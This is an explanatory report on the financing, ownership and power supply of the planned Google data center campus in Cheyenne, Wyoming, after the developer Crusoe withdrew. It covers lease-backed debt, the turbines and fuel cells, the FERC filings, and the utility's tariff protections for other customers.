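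This reading fits the public facts, but it is an inference because Crusoe's budget, Google's own estimate and the terms of their exclusive talks are private. There is also no public record of whether Google offered Crusoe a smaller role in Wyoming, such as putting up the buildings for a fee. If Google did and Crusoe refused, the two companies parted because they disagreed over terms, and Crusoe's reputation may have had little to do with it.

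## Why does a data center developer need a signed customer before it builds?

A data center developer needs a signed customer mainly because it can't borrow most of the construction money without one. Lenders expect the tenant's rent to repay the loan, so they want a long lease from a company that is very likely to pay. Crusoe could not have supplied that money itself. Investors valued the whole company at $10 billion in 2025, according to Torrence and colleagues, and the lowest published cost for the Cheyenne data center was about four times that.

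### From land to rent

A developer first spends its own money, often on an option to buy land at a fixed price within a limited time, and then on engineering studies, zoning applications and a power supply. Most of these costs are small compared with the buildings, but power equipment can be expensive even at this stage. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly prepay 10 to 15% to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue. Crusoe avoided much of this early expense in Cheyenne because Tallgrass was building the power plant and the prospective customer was advancing money to the utility.

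Once a tenant signs a lease, a bank or private lender provides a construction loan, and the developer and its partners put in the rest of the money. After the building is finished, the developer often sells bonds to repay that loan. The developer then pays the bondholders from the rent and keeps what is left.

*The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes what investors want from the lease. A common first term is 15 years, and the debt has to fit within it, because rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant can decline. The tenant should also pay the property taxes, insurance and maintenance, so that these costs don't reduce the rental income. The paper calls a tenant's right to leave whenever it likes "a non-starter".

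Some developers do build without a tenant. The property firm CBRE expects a fifth of the capacity under construction in the main US markets in 2026 to be unleased (*Midyear Outlook*, 2026). Fortune (2025) describes a 48-megawatt building in Santa Clara, California, that was still waiting for power. Its owner, Digital Realty, would not say whether the building had a tenant. Digital Realty typically spends 20 to 25% of the final cost on the empty shell, so it can put off most of the spending. It is also a large landlord that collects rent from other buildings. Crusoe's Cheyenne campus would have been nearly 40 times as large as the Santa Clara building.

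### Why the tenant's credit matters more than the developer's

Developers usually set up a separate company for each project to own the building and borrow the money. If that company can't pay, the lenders can take the building and its rent, but they normally have no claim on the developer's other assets.

If the developer goes bankrupt, the lenders can take over the building, and a well-drafted lease obliges the tenant to keep paying rent to the new owner. But a tenant's bankruptcy leaves the lenders with a huge building designed for one customer. According to Clifford Chance, the tenant's credit and any guarantee behind the rent set a ceiling on the bond's rating, however well the lease is drafted.

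The developer still matters, especially before the building is finished. Rent usually starts on completion, and *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina et al., 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, warns that a delay can let the tenant cancel the lease. Rating agencies also assess the company that will run the building. Crusoe's operating problems at Abilene could therefore have worried lenders as well as customers, even with Google's name on a lease.

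### A worked example

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of Crusoe's budget. Suppose a developer wants to build a 100-megawatt data center for $12 million per megawatt, excluding the computers. Kohli and colleagues give a range of $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the building alone, though CBRE puts the most demanding projects at $14 million to $16 million. Assume lenders provide 80% of the money at 6.5% interest, and the developer repays them in equal yearly payments over a 15-year lease.

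The yearly payment is the loan multiplied by 0.065 ÷ (1 − 1.065⁻¹⁵), or about 10.6% of the loan. Lenders also want room for error, so this estimate assumes they require the rent, after any costs the owner pays, to be 25% higher than the debt payments.

| | 100 MW | 1.8 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $1.2 billion | $21.6 billion |
| Loan (80%) | $960 million | $17.3 billion |
| Money from the developer and its partners | $240 million | $4.3 billion |
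| Yearly debt payments | $102 million | $1.8 billion |
| Yearly rent required | $128 million | $2.3 billion |

If no tenant signs, the developer's loss depends on how much it has already spent. Suppose it has spent 2% of the construction cost, or $24 million, on the smaller project when the talks fail. It loses that money, less whatever it can get for the site. If it had somehow borrowed the $960 million and finished the building, it would owe $102 million a year with no rent to cover it. In less than two and a half years, the total payments would exceed the $240 million that it and its partners had put in.

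A weaker tenant also makes the same building more expensive to finance. At 8.5% interest, yearly payments rise to about $116 million, which adds roughly $200 million over the lease. Lenders would probably offer a smaller loan too, so the developer would have to raise more money elsewhere.

### The Abilene loan of May 2025

Crusoe had already financed a campus this way in Texas. In May 2025, it announced funding for six more buildings at Abilene with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Hemmadi (2025), in *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI’s biggest data centre*, gives the total as $11.6 billion. The buildings were to add about 1 GW, so the cost was around $11.6 million per megawatt, close to the figure in the example.

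Lenders led by JPMorgan Chase provided $7.1 billion of this as a construction loan, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). That is about 61% of the total. For the first two buildings, the partners had borrowed $2.3 billion toward a $3.4 billion project, or 68%, based on figures in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). Both shares are well below the 80% in the example, so even with a strong tenant, Crusoe needed partners with a lot of money.

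Oracle was the tenant at Crusoe's Abilene campus. *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of an interview with Crusoe chief executive Chase Lochmiller, describes the financing as depending on a 15-year contract with a single investment-grade customer. "Investment grade" means that rating agencies consider a company fairly unlikely to default. In Cheyenne, Crusoe had its local approvals but no such contract to show a lender.

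### What exclusive talks cost a developer

During exclusive talks like Crusoe's in Wyoming, the developer usually turns away other customers. The prospective customer can study the power supply, design and price without worrying that a rival will take the site, and it can still decide not to sign. The public doesn't know how long Crusoe's talks were meant to last or whether the customer also promised not to negotiate elsewhere.

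Fermi, which plans an 11 GW campus near Amarillo, Texas, agreed to a non-binding lease in September 2025 with a possible tenant that had an investment-grade rating. The tenant later offered to advance up to $150 million for construction. According to AJ Bell's *Fermi loses out on $150 million advance from possible tenant*, Fermi began talking to other possible tenants only after the tenant's exclusivity period expired on a Tuesday night in December. That Thursday, the tenant withdrew the advance before Fermi had drawn any of it.

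The two companies were still discussing a lease, but after months with one customer, Fermi had neither a binding lease nor the money. Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem* (2026) reports that Fermi's chief executive had stepped down by April 2026 after the company struggled to find a main tenant.

Exclusive talks also tend to weaken the developer's bargaining position as it spends more. Suppose the developer in the example could sell its unfinished project for $10 million. Before spending anything, it would need to expect at least $24 million from a deal to cover its early costs. Once it has spent the money, any deal worth more than $10 million is better than selling. A customer that knows this can ask for a lower rent late in the talks, when the developer has few alternatives.

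The customer may also be under pressure. CBRE reports that only 1.4% of data center space in the main US markets was vacant in the second half of 2025, and Kohli and colleagues note that some people now think developers with power available have more bargaining power than hyperscalers. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe quickly found another tenant for the space Oracle and OpenAI had turned down. But in Cheyenne, the prospective customer could deal directly with the companies supplying the power, so Crusoe had much less bargaining power.

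### What an unsuccessful developer can still sell

A developer that fails to find a tenant can sell its land or land option, its approvals and engineering work, and any equipment orders or power agreements that it is allowed to transfer. Power is often the most valuable part. Kearl's firm, Enverus, estimates that the value of land with a power supply can rise more than 20-fold as the site gets closer to receiving electricity.

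Crusoe could not benefit much from this in Cheyenne. According to the newsletter Measured AI, the ranch that owned the site sold it to a Tallgrass subsidiary in December 2025, and Tallgrass was also building the power plant. Crusoe's subsidiary owned the local approvals, which were useful only to someone building on that land. Google had no reason to pay more for them than it would cost to obtain its own, including the cost of any delay. That could still be a large sum for a campus this size, but Crusoe had few other possible buyers.

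### A neocloud tenant with Google's backing

Torrence and colleagues described a neocloud lease as one idea for Wyoming. That lease would have needed Google's guarantee, because a lender puts little value on a young neocloud's promise to pay rent for 15 years but can rely on Google to cover it. Someone else would own the building and owe its debt, and Google would have to pay only if the neocloud did not.

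Google made a deal of this kind in August 2025 with TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner that had moved into AI data centers. TeraWulf agreed to lease more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity in upstate New York to the neocloud Fluidstack for ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying or becomes insolvent, Google must either pay a termination fee or pay the overdue rent and take over the lease, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. In return, Google received the right to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares for one cent each. Google later extended its support to cover $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, and its rights grew to about 14% of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*.

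Google's guarantee starts only when the lease does, after TeraWulf finishes the building, so lenders can't ask Google to pay the rent during construction. Google pledged its share rights to the lenders as partial protection until the guarantee takes effect. Clifford Chance places deals with such delayed support in its riskiest group, where bonds are rated below investment grade and pay more interest.

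The developer Hut 8 got better terms at River Bend, its campus in Louisiana. In December 2025, Fluidstack agreed to a 15-year, $7 billion lease for 245 megawatts there, with a guarantee from Google for the full term. Hut 8 then sold $3.25 billion of bonds at 6.192% interest, with the lowest investment-grade rating, BBB− (Hut 8, 2026). Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8, says the bonds covered 95% of the project's cost. Hut 8 also got back about $184 million it had already spent, and the bondholders have no claim on its other assets.

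The rent averages $467 million a year. That is nearly 40% more than the roughly $339 million a year it would take to repay the bonds in equal amounts over 15 years.

Even with a Google guarantee, a data center project's bond rating can depend on the terms of its contracts. An article on Longport describes a Citigroup analysis of three Fluidstack projects with Google guarantees, which together had issued nearly $11 billion of bonds. Their ratings ranged from investment grade to almost junk, depending on details such as whether the tenant could leave and whether the construction contract capped the cost.

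At River Bend's rent per megawatt, a guarantee for Cheyenne's 1.8 GW would have covered about $50 billion in rent over 15 years. That estimate is probably too high, because River Bend's 245 megawatts include only the computers, while the Cheyenne figure also includes cooling and other equipment. Even so, Google would have been guaranteeing tens of billions of dollars for a campus it did not own. No one has publicly explained why the idea went no further.

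### How many announced projects will be built?

Carson Kearl, the Enverus analyst, told Jean that most developers like Crusoe with large announced projects have not disclosed a tenant, and he thinks this is because they don't have one. He is probably right about many of them, but Crusoe had three campuses under contract with tenants it did not name.

Kearl also expects developers to cancel as many as 80 to 85% of the projects under discussion nationwide. He attributed this purely to supply constraints, such as how many chips will be available between now and about 2030, so the figure is not an estimate of how many projects lack a tenant. If there are enough chips for only a fifth of the planned buildings, the rest have no use, however good their sites are.

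The forecast therefore depends on how quickly chip production grows and which projects Kearl counts, but Jean's article gives no figures for either. Chipmakers may expand faster than Kearl expects, and developers could postpone projects until after 2030 instead of canceling them.

Other estimates suggest that a very high failure rate is at least plausible. According to Latitude Media, Aurora Energy Research counted 780 GW of announced US data centers, but only 277 GW, or 36%, remained after it removed the more speculative ones. More than half of the remaining capacity belonged to newcomers with little experience running data centers. Companies with a solid record and a manageable number of projects accounted for only 81 GW, about a tenth of the original total. Kearl's forecast would leave 117 to 156 GW if it covered the same projects.

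By April 2026, large users in Texas had requested 410 GW of connections to the main grid, and data centers accounted for over 87% of that. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of this data center demand "phantom", a share close to Kearl's. But grid requests are an especially poor guide to construction, because a developer may apply in several places for a single data center.

Cancellations so far are much lower. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter of 2026. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield puts the total value of planned development at nearly $2.3 trillion in its *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026). At $64 billion a quarter, canceling 80% of that would take about seven years, even if developers announced no new projects.

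This doesn't refute Kearl, because cancellations are rising and many projects end without an announcement. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas whose first 300 MW were supposed to open in 2026. They found no news after the announcement and no sign of construction in satellite images. A project like that may never appear in a count of cancellations.

Some counts also include delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That is twice McLaren's figure for the third quarter, but cancellations didn't necessarily fall in between, because a delayed project can still go ahead.

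A widely repeated claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation has a similar problem. It came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected that year was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline missed a lot of construction and took developers' unrealistic opening dates at face value. In six months, their forecasts had moved by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for leased ones. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but its distinction between announcements and construction is sound.

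Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most cancellations happen early, before a project has things like permits, a grid connection or a committed tenant. They consider a project more likely to go ahead once it has secured at least two of land, power and permits. By the time Crusoe left, the Cheyenne campus had land, local approvals and a power plan with major equipment on order, though the power plant still needed its air permit. It was therefore a much better prospect than most of the projects in Kearl's forecast, even without a signed lease.

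## How could the project continue without Crusoe?

Crusoe was responsible only for the data center buildings, so the companies providing the land, gas and power could carry on while Google replaced it. Besides Tallgrass and Black Hills, these included American Electric Power (AEP), one of the largest US utilities, which had bought fuel cells for the site through a subsidiary.

### Who owns each part

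measuredai traced most of the owners through public filings in August 2026. The picture changed a little in October, when Black Hills announced that it would invest $1.8 billion in new gas-fired generation for Google, according to Pattanaik (2026), in *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre*.

| Part of the campus | Owner |
|---|---|
| Land | Tallgrass |
| Gas pipeline to the site | Tallgrass |
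| Two large gas turbines | Tallgrass |
| Smaller gas turbines | Tallgrass, possibly with Black Hills |
| Fuel cells | AEP subsidiary |
| Substation at the power plant | Tallgrass |
| Robinson Substation, which connects the site to the grid | Black Hills |
| Data center buildings | Google, in place of Crusoe |

Much of this equipment does not exist yet, so some rows of the table list the future owner. Google's buildings will stand on land that Tallgrass still owned in August. In July, after Crusoe left, Tallgrass bought about 640 more acres from the same ranch, which it probably would not have done if it thought the campus was in trouble.

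Google and Tallgrass now also want exclusive use of 1,700 acres of state land, potentially for 70 years. The state put off its decision in early December, according to *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease* (Bleizeffer, 2026).

Google may have brought in another company to do some of Crusoe's work. Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system* lists Google's partners in November as Tallgrass, Black Hills, AEP and Related Digital, which develops data centers.

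### Small turbines, large turbines and fuel cells

The Cheyenne Power Hub, Tallgrass's power site next to the data center, will start with small gas turbines derived from jet engines. These turbines, some of which come mounted on trailers, start quickly and take much less time to install than a large power plant. Tallgrass plans to run the first data center buildings on temporary turbines until the main plant is ready. Others will stay permanently to add to the main plant's output and provide backup when part of it stops.

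The small turbines waste a lot of fuel. A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot gases spin the blades that drive a generator. A simple turbine then releases the exhaust into the air while it is still hundreds of degrees hot.

The main plant will have two combined-cycle units, each built around a Mitsubishi M501JAC, a very large gas turbine. Heat from the turbine's exhaust boils water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This typically produces about 50% more electricity from the same gas, so it makes sense to run these units all the time and keep the small ones mainly for support.

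Under the industry's standard test conditions, which assume sea level and a temperature of 59°F, the two units would produce 1.33 GW. In Cheyenne they will produce about 12.7% less:

1.33 GW × (1 − 0.127) = 1.16 GW

Mitsubishi Power gives almost the same figure, 1,150 megawatts. Most of the loss comes from the altitude. A turbine's compressor draws in a roughly fixed volume of air each second, and at about 6,200 feet the air pressure is around 20% lower than at sea level, so that volume contains less oxygen. The turbine has to burn less fuel, and a smaller mass of hot gas passes through the blades. The cool climate probably recovers some of the loss, because cold air is denser.

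The fuel cells are the third source of power. They run on the same natural gas, but convert it to electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy makes them, and AEP's subsidiary will install them in three yards that it leases from Tallgrass. The yards cover 86.8 acres in total.

measuredai put the fuel cells' capacity at about 650 MW in August, while Williams (2026), in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant*, put it at 702 MW in October. The air permit allows up to 900 MW, and AEP's purchase agreement with Bloom covers up to 1 GW, but the October figure is the best guide to what AEP intends to build.

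The fuel cells will cost $4 billion in total (Patel, 2026, *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*), or about $5.7 million per megawatt at that size. That is expensive, but fuel cells come from the factory in small units, so AEP can install them in stages instead of waiting for a large turbine.

All the generators depend on Tallgrass's new 7.2-mile pipeline, a branch of its Rockies Express Pipeline. The branch can carry 419,000 dekatherms of gas a day, or about 5.1 GW of energy. If the generators turn half of that into electricity, they can produce roughly 2.6 GW. That is enough to run the whole campus at full load, but the pipeline can't supply every generator at full capacity at the same time.

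### The air permit and the change of turbines

A plant that burns this much gas needs an air permit. Tallgrass received one on 2 July 2026, about three weeks after Crusoe's exit became public. On 21 July it applied to change it. Both versions keep the two large turbines, and measuredai gives these totals for the turbines, excluding the fuel cells:

| | Permit of 2 July | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
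| Large turbines | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller turbines | 40 | 54 |
| Output under standard conditions | 2.76 GW | 2.58 GW |
| Output at the site | 2.20 GW | 1.83 GW |

Tallgrass wants to install more machines but generate less power. Subtracting the main plant's 1.16 GW shows that the smaller turbines would provide 0.67 GW at the site instead of 1.04 GW, a cut of more than a third.

The site figure for the new turbines is oddly low. They would produce about 1.25 GW under standard conditions, so by that figure they would lose nearly half their output in Cheyenne, while the large turbines lose about an eighth. Altitude alone is unlikely to explain such a large loss. Tallgrass may have left some standby turbines out of the site total or assumed limits on the turbines' output.

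measuredai connects the smaller total to Google's decision to build four data center buildings instead of five. The timing fits, because Tallgrass applied for the change three weeks after Google filed its plan. But Black Hills was still describing a 1.8 GW data center in August, so a drop in demand is not an obvious reason for Tallgrass to want less generation.

Another possibility is that Tallgrass changed suppliers to get turbines sooner. The original permit relied on GE Vernova for the small turbines. The new version has none from GE and instead uses 30 from Baker Hughes and 24 from Mitsubishi. Turbine makers have long waiting lists, so a buyer may take whichever machines are available. Tallgrass may also expect other companies to supply more of the power, since AEP has slightly expanded its fuel cell plans and Black Hills is adding its own gas generation.

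Regulators had still not approved the change in August. If they refused it, Tallgrass could keep the existing permit, so a refusal would threaten the choice of small turbines but not the plant itself.

### From the power plant to a server

A 230,000-volt line about 1,000 feet long carries electricity from the large units to Tallgrass's substation on the northern edge of the power site. Similar short lines connect the smaller turbines and the fuel cells to it.

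Black Hills buys the electricity at the power site. Transformers in the substation lower the voltage to 34,500 volts, and about twenty lines, each about 1.5 miles long, carry the power to the data center. If the lines share the load equally, each carries about 90 MW when the campus is at full power. At the data center, more transformers lower the voltage further, and power supplies next to the servers convert the electricity to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

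The megawatt-hour has traveled about two miles without entering Black Hills' transmission network, but Black Hills has bought it from Tallgrass and sold it to Google.

Two half-mile lines also connect the power site to the wider grid, running from Tallgrass's substation to Robinson Substation, which Black Hills started building in June. No more than 600 MW can flow from the site to the utility's network, about a third of the 1.8 GW from Tallgrass and AEP's generators. The companies therefore needed a data center to use the rest, but Crusoe didn't have to be the one to build it.

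The 600 MW limit applies to power leaving the site. It does not establish how much the campus could draw from the grid if its own generators failed, which was state senator Cale Case's concern in January.

### Is the plant "behind the meter"?

Crusoe's slogan, "bring your own power", implied that the campus would not buy electricity from the utility. Tallgrass's air permit application gave the same impression by describing "a behind-the-meter power generation facility". The term normally means that a customer takes power directly from a plant on its own site, so the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter and the utility doesn't sell it.

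Tallgrass gave a different account to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity sales. In July 2026, its subsidiary Cheyenne Power Hub told FERC that the generators would sell all their output to Black Hills Energy, a utility that would then serve the data center "through a retail sale". This arrangement would apply to both the turbines and the fuel cells in all three phases of the project that the company described.

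The difference makes some sense because the two regulators need different information. An air regulator wants to know what the plant burns, how much it pollutes and where it stands. The plant stands beside the data center and feeds it over dedicated lines, so "behind-the-meter" is a loose but understandable description. FERC needs to know who is selling to whom. Tallgrass therefore had much more reason to describe the sale precisely to FERC, and measuredai is right to rely on that account. The agreements Google signed with Black Hills in October also fit it.

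*How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (Jean, June 2026) quotes Wes Ashton, a vice president at the utility, as saying that large customers can negotiate different arrangements, including behind-the-meter generation and power from the open market. Black Hills' tariff therefore did not force the companies to sell through the utility, and they seem to have chosen to do so.

Google had reasons to like this arrangement. In November 2025, Amanda Peterson Corio, its global head of data center energy, said the company preferred data centers with a grid connection. She said Google would explore building power plants beside them only where regulators allow it, and would work toward connecting both to the grid. Google is willing to own power plants, having bought the energy developer Intersect Power in March 2026, but in Cheyenne it could get power from new plants without owning them and remain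 an ordinary customer of the utility.

Tallgrass probably benefits too. In much of the US, a company that sells electricity directly to a customer in a utility's territory risks being regulated by the state as a utility. Selling to Black Hills avoids that risk.

AEP has a 20-year contract to sell the fuel cells' entire output to Google, but it can't also sell the same electricity to Black Hills. measuredai treats AEP's contract as a commercial agreement on top of the physical sale, which seems the most sensible reading. Google and AEP can agree on what the fuel cells will earn even if the electricity reaches Google through Black Hills.

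### The request to federal regulators

In July, Tallgrass requested a waiver for its substation and the lines leading to it. Federal rules generally require owners of transmission lines to let other companies use them on published terms. Power plant owners often ask FERC to exempt short private lines from these rules, and Tallgrass probably wanted the same exemption.

Tallgrass asked for a decision by 1 September because it planned to start raising money for the project that month. It also said it would soon apply for permission to sell wholesale power at negotiated prices, and told FERC that its choice of generators was "not yet final and may change".

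FERC had not ruled on the waiver request when measuredai described it in August. Google and Black Hills signed long-term agreements in October, which suggests that the waiver had not become a serious obstacle. FERC may still not have granted it by then, because the companies could have signed while the request was pending or made their agreements conditional on approval.

### Is there enough power for 1.8 GW?

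Black Hills planned to serve the campus under its Large Power Contract Service, a tariff it created after Microsoft chose Cheyenne for a data center. Each customer on this tariff must have enough generating capacity, its own or under contract, to cover at least 115% of its actual peak load each month. The extra 15% allows for breakdowns. For a campus running at 1.8 GW, the requirement is:

1.8 GW × 1.15 = 2.07 GW

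The requirement rises with the load, so Google doesn't need all of this capacity on the first day. When the load reaches 500 MW, for example, the campus will need 575 MW of capacity.

Enerdata puts the total supply planned for the project at about 2.7 GW. That is 0.63 GW more than the minimum and half as much again as the campus needs at full load. A rough sum using the proposed turbines and the October figure for the fuel cells comes out slightly lower:

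| Source | Output at the site |
|---|---|
| Two combined-cycle units | 1.16 GW |
| Fuel cells | 0.70 GW |
| Smaller turbines, after the proposed change | 0.67 GW |
| Total | 2.53 GW |

With the smaller turbines in the original permit, the total would be 2.90 GW. Enerdata's figure is between the two totals and may include generation that Black Hills plans to build.

The surplus provides less backup than it appears to. Together, the combined-cycle units and fuel cells can produce 1.86 GW, barely more than the campus needs. If one of the large units stops, they can produce only 1.28 GW, 0.52 GW less than the campus needs. The smaller turbines in the table could fill that gap with 0.15 GW to spare. Without those turbines, Google would have to shut down more than a quarter of the campus or take power from the grid.

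Some of the smaller turbines are temporary, however. The campus's long-term backup capacity will depend on how many turbines Tallgrass keeps and what Black Hills builds with its $1.8 billion. Black Hills' generation might add to Tallgrass's turbines or replace some of them.

Black Hills could not cover a large shortfall from its existing system. Its Cheyenne utility set a record peak of 439 MW in July 2026, and the campus at full load would use about 4.1 times as much power as all the utility's customers did at that peak. Even the 15% reserve, 270 MW, is more than 60% of the record.

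*Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration* (Schlachter, 2026), a presentation from the same month, puts the Cheyenne peak at only about 300 MW. Schlachter works for Black Hills, but this figure is probably out of date. According to measuredai, the record had risen by 40.7% in three years, which would make the earlier peak about 312 MW. *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout* (Howland, 2026) also gives the higher number, and reports that the utility is working on 3 GW of data center projects in the near term, with another 2.5 GW at an earlier stage.

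Black Hills' 2026 resource plan, which sets out how the utility will meet demand, includes no generation for Google's campus. The utility leaves the capacity needs of all customers on this tariff, including Microsoft and Meta, out of the plan because it arranges their supply separately. The omission therefore doesn't by itself suggest that Black Hills doubted the project.

### When will the campus get power?

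The day after Crusoe's statement, Black Hills announced that first service would slip from the first quarter of 2027 to early 2028. The timing alone does not show that Crusoe caused the delay.

But the power supply would probably have missed its original date even if Crusoe had stayed. Tallgrass didn't get its air permit until July 2026, and federal law generally bars building a large new source of air pollution without one. That left nine months at most to install and test the first turbines. Black Hills also needed Robinson Substation, which regulators approved only in May. Crusoe had not planned to begin work on drainage and roads until early 2026. Its exit may have added to the delay.

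The main power plant is unlikely to be ready in early 2028. Power Technology reported that installation of parts for the first large turbine could begin as early as July 2026, but Tallgrass expects the construction workforce at the power site to peak at 2,740 in early 2028. A workforce does not normally peak just as construction is finishing, so the first servers will probably run on the small turbines, the fuel cells or both.

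AEP has a strong reason to keep to its own schedule. It plans to have the fuel cells in service by 2028, and they must be ready by the end of that year to qualify for a federal tax credit. Even a 10% credit on a $4 billion plant would be worth $400 million.

According to Enerdata's summary of the October agreements, the campus's power demand will rise between 2027 and 2030. A 2027 start would be slightly earlier than the date Black Hills gave in June, perhaps because the first electricity will be used to test equipment before regular service begins, or because the companies made up some time over the summer. The campus will take years to reach full size, with construction continuing until 2031, according to Laramie County's planning director.

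## Who loses money if the customer leaves?

Google would probably lose the most if it abandoned the Cheyenne campus, because it owns the data center project and has signed power contracts of about 20 years. Tallgrass, AEP and Black Hills would lose whatever those contracts don't cover. Under the rules for large customers, households and small businesses in Cheyenne would be the last to bear any losses, but those rules are untested because no large customer has left yet.

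Until Google signed the main power contracts in October 2026, the utility was carrying more of the risk than its public statements implied.

### The refundable advances

Manufacturers of large power equipment expect payments in stages, starting long before delivery, so Black Hills had to start paying for equipment before it had a contract to supply the campus. Under the reservation agreement of 22 April 2026, as measuredai describes it, Google advances cash, which the utility uses to pay suppliers for generating equipment that the utility may eventually own.

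The sum Black Hills disclosed grew from $201 million in early May, about two weeks after signing, to $285 million at the end of June. In July the two sides raised the ceiling to $377 million. Even that was for only part of the power supply. In August, Linn Evans, the chief executive, told an analyst that the reserved equipment would not cover all 1.8 GW.

With the advances, Black Hills didn't have to borrow to hold its place in the queue. But they were refundable, which protects the customer rather than the utility. Black Hills recorded the $285 million as a current liability, a debt it may have to settle within a year. If the talks had failed, it could have owed Google the full amount after passing the money on to suppliers.

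Black Hills called the arrangement a bridge to the final contracts. If the arrangement ended without a renewal, the company planned to repay the advances from its credit line, short-term loans and sales of new shares. It could probably have done so, but not comfortably, because the $377 million ceiling is about 40% of what Black Hills plans to invest in an average year across the eight states where it operates.

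The utility's loss would have been smaller than the refund, because it would still have had the equipment or its place in the manufacturers' queues. If it had resold these for 80% of what it paid, for example, it would have lost about $75 million on $377 million. With turbines as scarce as they were in 2026, it might have lost nothing. The utility would lose more if Google left because AI companies in general were cutting back, since many other buyers would then be trying to sell turbines too.

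It is not clear who would have paid for such a loss. measuredai found that none of Black Hills' published rules for large customers mentions advances of this kind, so the rules don't settle how the utility should record, refund or convert them. Black Hills' shareholders would have been the obvious candidates, but the utility could have asked regulators to let it recover some of the money from customers.

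The agreement was due to end on 31 August, but the final contracts came in early October, so the two sides presumably extended it. Google was also paying about $20.5 million for Robinson Substation, a small sum by comparison.

### How a departing customer can raise other people's bills

A regulated utility adds up its costs, including an approved profit on the plants and lines it has paid for, and regulators decide how to divide the total among its customers. Most of these costs are fixed, so if a utility builds a power plant for one large customer and that customer leaves, the utility still has to repay the loan on the plant. Regulators can make the remaining customers pay more or make the utility's shareholders take the loss.

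This matters more in Cheyenne than in a big city because the utility is small. The company, legally named Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power, had about 41,000 customers when it drew up its rules for data centers. Split evenly among them, $377 million would come to about $9,200 each.

### A tariff written for Microsoft

The Large Power Contract Service tariff is the main protection against losses if a customer leaves. It grew out of a 2011 request to the utility for a proposal to serve a large data center. The utility filed the tariff with the Wyoming Public Service Commission in October 2015, and Microsoft told the commission that its plans in Cheyenne depended on approval.

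The commission approved the tariff in July 2016. It noted that the new load could nearly double the utility's existing load, and called the tariff "the beginning of a controlled experiment" under its supervision. Google's campus would be a much larger addition, at about four times the utility's record peak.

Each customer on the tariff pays the costs it causes, and the utility doesn't assign it any share of the power plants that serve everyone else. The customer must also meet the 115% capacity requirement and, since a 2024 amendment, provide its own backup generation on site.

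A customer on this tariff doesn't help pay for the old power plants, so its departure doesn't affect how they are paid for. The risk is in whatever the utility has built or bought specially for that customer. The tariff assigns those costs to the customer, but a customer that has left will pay them only if its contract requires it to and it still has the money.

Wes Ashton, the Black Hills vice president, told Jean that the tariff confines the risk to the large customer. The company points out that it has asked for only one rate increase in the past decade, while serving about a dozen data center sites. Ashton thinks data centers have even helped other customers by paying for improvements to the grid, though he had no figure for this.

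The record is less reassuring than it sounds. Jean explains that the single increase refers to base rates, that the utility passes changes in fuel and power costs on to customers separately, and that no large customer has yet scaled back or left.

The data centers Black Hills already serves also differ from Google's in how they get their power. In Black Hills Corp.'s *BKH Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, managers said the 600 MW of data center demand in their financial plan needed very little investment, because they expected to serve most of it with electricity bought on the market. That demand comes from Microsoft and Meta, and if either left, Black Hills could largely stop buying power for that customer. A power plant built for Google would be much harder to get rid of, so ten good years with Microsoft are weak evidence of what would happen if Google left.

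### The transmission charge proposed in June 2026

The tariff was designed mainly for generation, but the utility also expects to build power lines and substations for its new customers. On 19 June 2026, ten days after Crusoe's statement about Wyoming, the utility asked the commission to approve a separate transmission charge. It wanted a decision by 1 September so that the charge could start in January 2027.

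The charge would apply to customers on the Large Power Contract Service tariff and to others with dedicated transmission facilities of at least 25 MW. They would pay the full cost of new transmission built for them, plus part of the cost of the shared network in proportion to their load.

Three conditions would make it expensive to leave or to use less power than promised:

- **Binding forecasts.** Each customer forecasts its demand for ten years. It can raise the forecast later but can't lower it. If it forecasts 500 MW and uses only 300 MW, it should still have to pay for the network it asked for.
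- **Exit fees.** A customer that leaves early owes a payment toward the costs it leaves behind.
- **Collateral.** The customer has to provide security, which the utility can use if the customer fails to pay.

An exit fee is worth very little if the company that owes it has no money. Google is developing the campus through a subsidiary, so the utility needs either collateral or a promise from the parent company to pay.

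Under this proposal, the utility would also earn a return on lines while it is still building them. Customers normally start paying for a line once it is in use. Large customers would start earlier, so the utility would have less of its own money at risk if one of them left during construction.

Ten years is short for a power line, which can easily last 40. If a customer left in year 11, the exit fee would have to cover much of the line's remaining cost. Whether it would depends on how the utility calculates the fee.

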